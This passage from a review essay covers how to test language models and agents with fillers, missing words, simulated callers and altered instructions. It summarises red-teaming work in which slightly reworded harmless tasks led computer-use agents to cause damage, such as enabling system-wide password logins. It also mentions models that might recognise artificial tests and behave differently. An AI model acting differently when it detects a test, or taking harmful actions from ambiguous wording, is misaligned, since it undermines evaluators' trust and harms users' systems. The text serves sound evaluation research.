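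*SpokenUS* places half of most kinds of disfluency near details such as dates and names, citing earlier findings that speakers hesitate more when they have to retrieve precise information. If those findings hold, Dialpad's decision to leave numbers and email addresses unchanged makes its test fairer to the agent but less like a real call.

The Dialpad audit compared the company's own algorithm with alternatives, and all the researchers worked for Dialpad. They acknowledge that control isn't the same as realism, and that they didn't measure human callers or the effect on an agent's performance. The audit is good evidence that prompts give poor control over disfluency, but weak evidence that the algorithm's output sounds more human.

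### Does the simulated caller do what the settings promise?

The audit also tested the simulated caller's instructions from Ray and colleagues' *τ-Voice*. These instructions tell the caller to use words such as "um" and "you know", but another line tells it to avoid filler words. All three models produced only about 12 or 13 fillers per 1,000 words, and 11% to 15% of their replies contained any disfluency.

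The contradiction wasn't the main cause. When Wang and colleagues removed the line against fillers, the rate of disfluencies rose by about a fifth in gpt-4o-mini and fell slightly in the other two models. Ray and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which the audit didn't cover, so their callers may have hesitated more often. Still, asking for fillers in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a test will contain many of them.

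The gap between settings and behaviour extends beyond words. In 20 *τ-Voice* calls, the simulated caller interrupted the agent 219 times, about twice for every three of the agent's turns, but gave only 13 listening signals such as "mm-hmm". This isn't typical of callers, so an agent that copes badly in these calls may do better with ordinary callers.

Testers should therefore count what the simulator produced and report it next to the agent's score, instead of publishing only the settings, since a word count takes seconds. For fillers and missing words, they should report the number per 100 words, their positions, and the share of prompts that stayed unchanged.

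### Can listeners judge realism?

Human ratings are a limited check on realism because people can rate simulated conversations above real ones. Ten people rated conversations from real callers and from several simulators, including *SpokenUS*, on a scale of 1 to 5. *SpokenUS* scored 4.11 for the authenticity of its spoken behaviour, while the human recordings scored 3.80. It also scored higher than the human recordings on voice quality and conversational flow.

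A simulator can't be more human than humans, so the listeners must also have been rating something else, perhaps clarity or how pleasant the speaker sounded. The conversations also differed in content because each simulator pursued the caller's goal differently. High ratings are useful evidence that listeners accept the speech, but they don't establish that real callers talk like that.

Comparing behaviour directly is more informative. *SpokenUS* tracked when callers revealed details such as the date and the number of guests. People revealed them gradually, and its own model did so at nearly the same pace. General-purpose audio models gave most of the details in the first few turns, and telling one of them to give only one or two per turn hardly changed this. Testers could compare fillers in the same way by plotting their positions in real and generated speech.

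Another option is to mix real transcripts with generated ones and see whether a classifier can tell them apart. An accuracy near 50% would mean that it can't. The classifier would also help with the worry that a model might recognise an artificial test and behave differently. HIVE's inserted fillers might be easy to recognise, because no speaker is likely to produce a filler after every fourth token. To find out whether recognition changes the model's behaviour, the tester would also have to compare its responses to realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same items.

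### Is the request itself plausible?

Realistic hesitations don't help much if nobody would make the request. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, dealt with this problem for computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen as a person would. They wanted to find small changes to harmless instructions that lead an agent to do damage. Their method, AutoElicit, includes several checks on plausibility:

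1. It starts from existing tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, and excludes harmful requests and instructions planted by an attacker.
2. It records the starting screen and a typical run of the task, so that a language model can propose harms that could plausibly occur during that task.
3. The language model makes a minimal change to the instruction.
4. The agent carries out the changed instruction, and AutoElicit uses the result to revise the wording while checking it against criteria for realism and harmlessness.

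The process produced 361 initial changes. Jones and colleagues later published 117 successful changes that people had verified. In one example, the user wanted an account with limited access to a server. After a subtle change to the wording, the agent switched on password logins for the whole system, which made every account easier to attack.

These changes mostly rely on ambiguity, so the study can't show whether "um" or a missing article makes an agent dangerous. But its screening would suit tests of filler words and missing words, especially its practice of starting from a real task and changing as little as possible.

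The generated instructions may be plausible without being common. AutoElicit found harm from up to 72.5% of its initial changes to operating-system tasks when the agent was Claude 4.5 Haiku, but it had kept revising the instructions until something went wrong. A user might well type any of them, yet the chance that an ordinary instruction causes harm could be far lower. Estimating that chance would require a random sample of real instructions or recordings.

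### When is a new version a new test?

There are 969 ways to delete three of the 19 words in the pen problem:

> (19 × 18 × 17) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 969

Each deletion gives a different string, but 409 of the strings are missing at least one of the numbers 3, 12 and 5. There are 364 strings that keep all three numbers and the words "each" and "day". Most of these are still the same arithmetic problem, with the answer 180, but a few are not. For example, deleting "How many pens" turns the second sentence into "does it sell in 5 days?", which is a yes-or-no question.

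So the number of distinct strings is a poor measure of how many different questions a test contains, and different questions can still expose the same fault. If a model fails on 40 of the 364 strings because it always skips the multiplication by five, the tester has found only one fault.

HIVE contains a striking example of different strings with similar effects. The two models that Hu and colleagues used to tidy conversational questions rarely chose the same wording, yet the average losses were nearly the same on most benchmarks:

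| Benchmark | Tidied by Qwen2.5-7B | Tidied by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −6.6 | −6.4 |
| GSM-Symbolic | −6.1 | −5.4 |
| GSM1k | −4.4 | −4.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| TruthfulQA | −2.5 | −2.2 |
| HumanEval | −6.3 | −11.0 |

The figures are percentage-point changes from scores on the clean questions. The choice of rewriter seemed to make much difference only on HumanEval's programming tasks, where results vary a great deal anyway. On the other benchmarks, a second set of wordings made little difference to the average. It could still have exposed different individual failures, which comparing the two lists of failed items would show.

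Extra versions of a question also add less statistical evidence than extra questions do. Suppose a tester makes m versions of each question, giving n prompts in total, and the results for two versions of the same question have a correlation of r. The test is then worth roughly this many independent questions:

> n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With five versions of each of 200 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same question, the 1,000 prompts give about as much information about the average as 333 independent questions. If the correlation is 0.8, they give about as much as 238. A tester who can run 1,000 prompts and wants an average loss should therefore usually find more questions first. Several versions of one question are more useful for finding which position or missing word causes an error.

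### Covering different meanings

Software testers have long divided possible inputs into classes that a program should treat alike and tested at least one input from each. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents that use software tools. The method, also known as TAI3, starts from descriptions of each tool and the details it needs.

One of their examples is a smart lock that can give guests access for a limited time. For a detail such as the start time, a user's request can fall into one of three categories:

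- **Valid:** The request gives a usable time, and the agent should carry it out.
- **Invalid:** The request asks for something impossible or unsupported, and the agent should refuse or give a warning.
- **Underspecified:** The request leaves out something essential, and the agent should ask.

A language model divides each category further, for example by date format, and writes one simple request for each resulting class, so even unusual classes get at least one test.

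Feng and colleagues then checked how many of their classes two existing benchmarks covered. Agent-SafetyBench's 100 test cases for a tool that finds a search box on a web page covered only one of six classes. ToolEmu's four test cases for the smart lock's guest access covered five of 19, so having more tests does not guarantee more variety. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the benchmarks, because Feng and colleagues' method defined the classes and the benchmarks had other aims.

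Classes of this kind also avoid rewarding a model for ignoring changes. A model that overlooks every small difference would pass all the tests in which "um" shouldn't matter, but would fail when someone deletes the "not" from "do not cancel". HIVE has one such control, which relabels the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct letter changes. Average accuracy changed by less than a point on both benchmarks, so the models were evidently reading the options.

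A tester could draw up similar classes for fillers and missing words. Fillers might be classed by where the "um" falls, such as next to a number, between two clauses or before the final question, and by the kind of prompt, such as a factual question, an order or a reply to a request for confirmation. Missing words could be classed by whether they are function or content words and whether the meaning can be recovered without them. A few prompts for each combination would probably reveal more than hundreds of random insertions.

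### Searching for failures

After defining the classes, a tester still has to choose among many wordings within each. Running them all may be impractical if every run involves an agent. Feng and colleagues have a language model rewrite a request and discard any version that changes the user's intention. A small model then estimates how hard each remaining version is to interpret, and only the five it rates hardest go to the agent.

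One rewriting strategy adds hesitation between two options, which resembles a spoken self-correction. Others split an amount into a sum or add uncertainty about a time. The method stores strategies that caused errors and reuses them on similar requests. The results combine all the strategies, so they don't show how often hesitation alone misleads an agent.

The simpler method used for comparison had a language model revise its own attempts without the ranking or the memory. In all 45 combinations of agent, subject area and category, *INTENTEST* found an error in more classes than the simpler method did, by an average of about 6 percentage points. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it found at least one error in 61% of the valid finance classes, compared with 41.5% for the simpler method.

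That 61% is not the agent's failure rate, since the method had five attempts at each class. If the attempts were independent and each had a 17% chance of causing an error, at least one would succeed 61% of the time:

> 1 − 0.83^5 ≈ 0.61

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, searched a smaller and better-defined set of changes. Their models drove a simulated car on a motorway, choosing actions such as changing lanes or slowing down. A prompt could ask for one of two driving styles and include any of 15 combinations of sensor readings. It could also add sensor noise, shuffle the order of the details or leave out worked examples. This gives 240 settings:

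> 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240

The search used adaptive stress testing, in which a program looks for conditions that make a system fail. The program changes one part of the prompt at a time and asks the model for five decisions after each change. It rewards changes that make the decisions less consistent or their results worse, and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose what to try next based on those rewards. Testing all 240 settings in 20 traffic situations takes 24,000 model calls, so the researchers also tried searches that covered only 60 settings.

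In the full search, the model gave more than two different actions in about 45% of the settings. In the partial searches, it did so in 41% to 47%, depending on the version. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search is an efficient substitute. But a random sample of 60 settings would also be expected to give about 45%, and a search that was good at finding such settings should have given a higher share. These figures therefore support testing a sample, but not the extra complexity of a guided search.

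Feng and colleagues make the more convincing case for guidance, because they did compare their ranking with a random choice from the same 15 candidates, and the ranking exposed more errors. Neither study isolates fillers. For short written questions, where each test runs quickly, random selection within each class is probably good enough. Guidance is more attractive for voice agents, where a single test can take minutes.

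### Do combined changes expose more?

Real speech rarely has only one irregularity, so it seems natural to combine several. *SpokenUS* combines disfluency with interruptions, emotion, and details that the caller gives over several turns. It compares its conversations with those of a simpler simulator, using 84 conversations in which the caller conveyed every detail, and scores the agent from 0 to 100 on how accurately it recorded those details.

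When GPT-4.1-mini read the callers' words as text, it scored 73.8 with *SpokenUS* and 86.8 with the simpler simulator. When it read a speech recogniser's transcript instead, its score fell by 24.3 points with *SpokenUS* and by 3.7 with the simpler simulator. The agent often accepted a wrongly transcribed detail without asking the caller to confirm it, especially when the detail came with a disfluency.

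The richer simulator exposed many more errors, but the design makes it impossible to tell which behaviour caused the increase or whether the combination mattered. Combining behaviours doesn't necessarily add their harms together, since HIVE's rambling rewrites did no more damage with fillers than without them.

To test a combination properly, a tester needs four versions of each question: clean, with fillers, with missing words, and with both. Suppose fillers alone lower the score by 2 points, missing words alone lower it by 1, and the two together lower it by 5. The combination then lowers the score by 2 points more than the two separate effects added together. This estimate combines noise from four runs, so it needs more questions than measuring the effect of fillers alone.

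The combined version also needs its own check on meaning, because two changes that are harmless separately can together make a question ambiguous. "A shop sells 3 boxes 12 pens each day" still suggests 12 pens in each box, and so does "3 boxes of um, 12 pens". But "3 boxes um, 12 pens" could be a self-correction from three boxes to 12 pens, which would make 60 a reasonable answer instead of 180.
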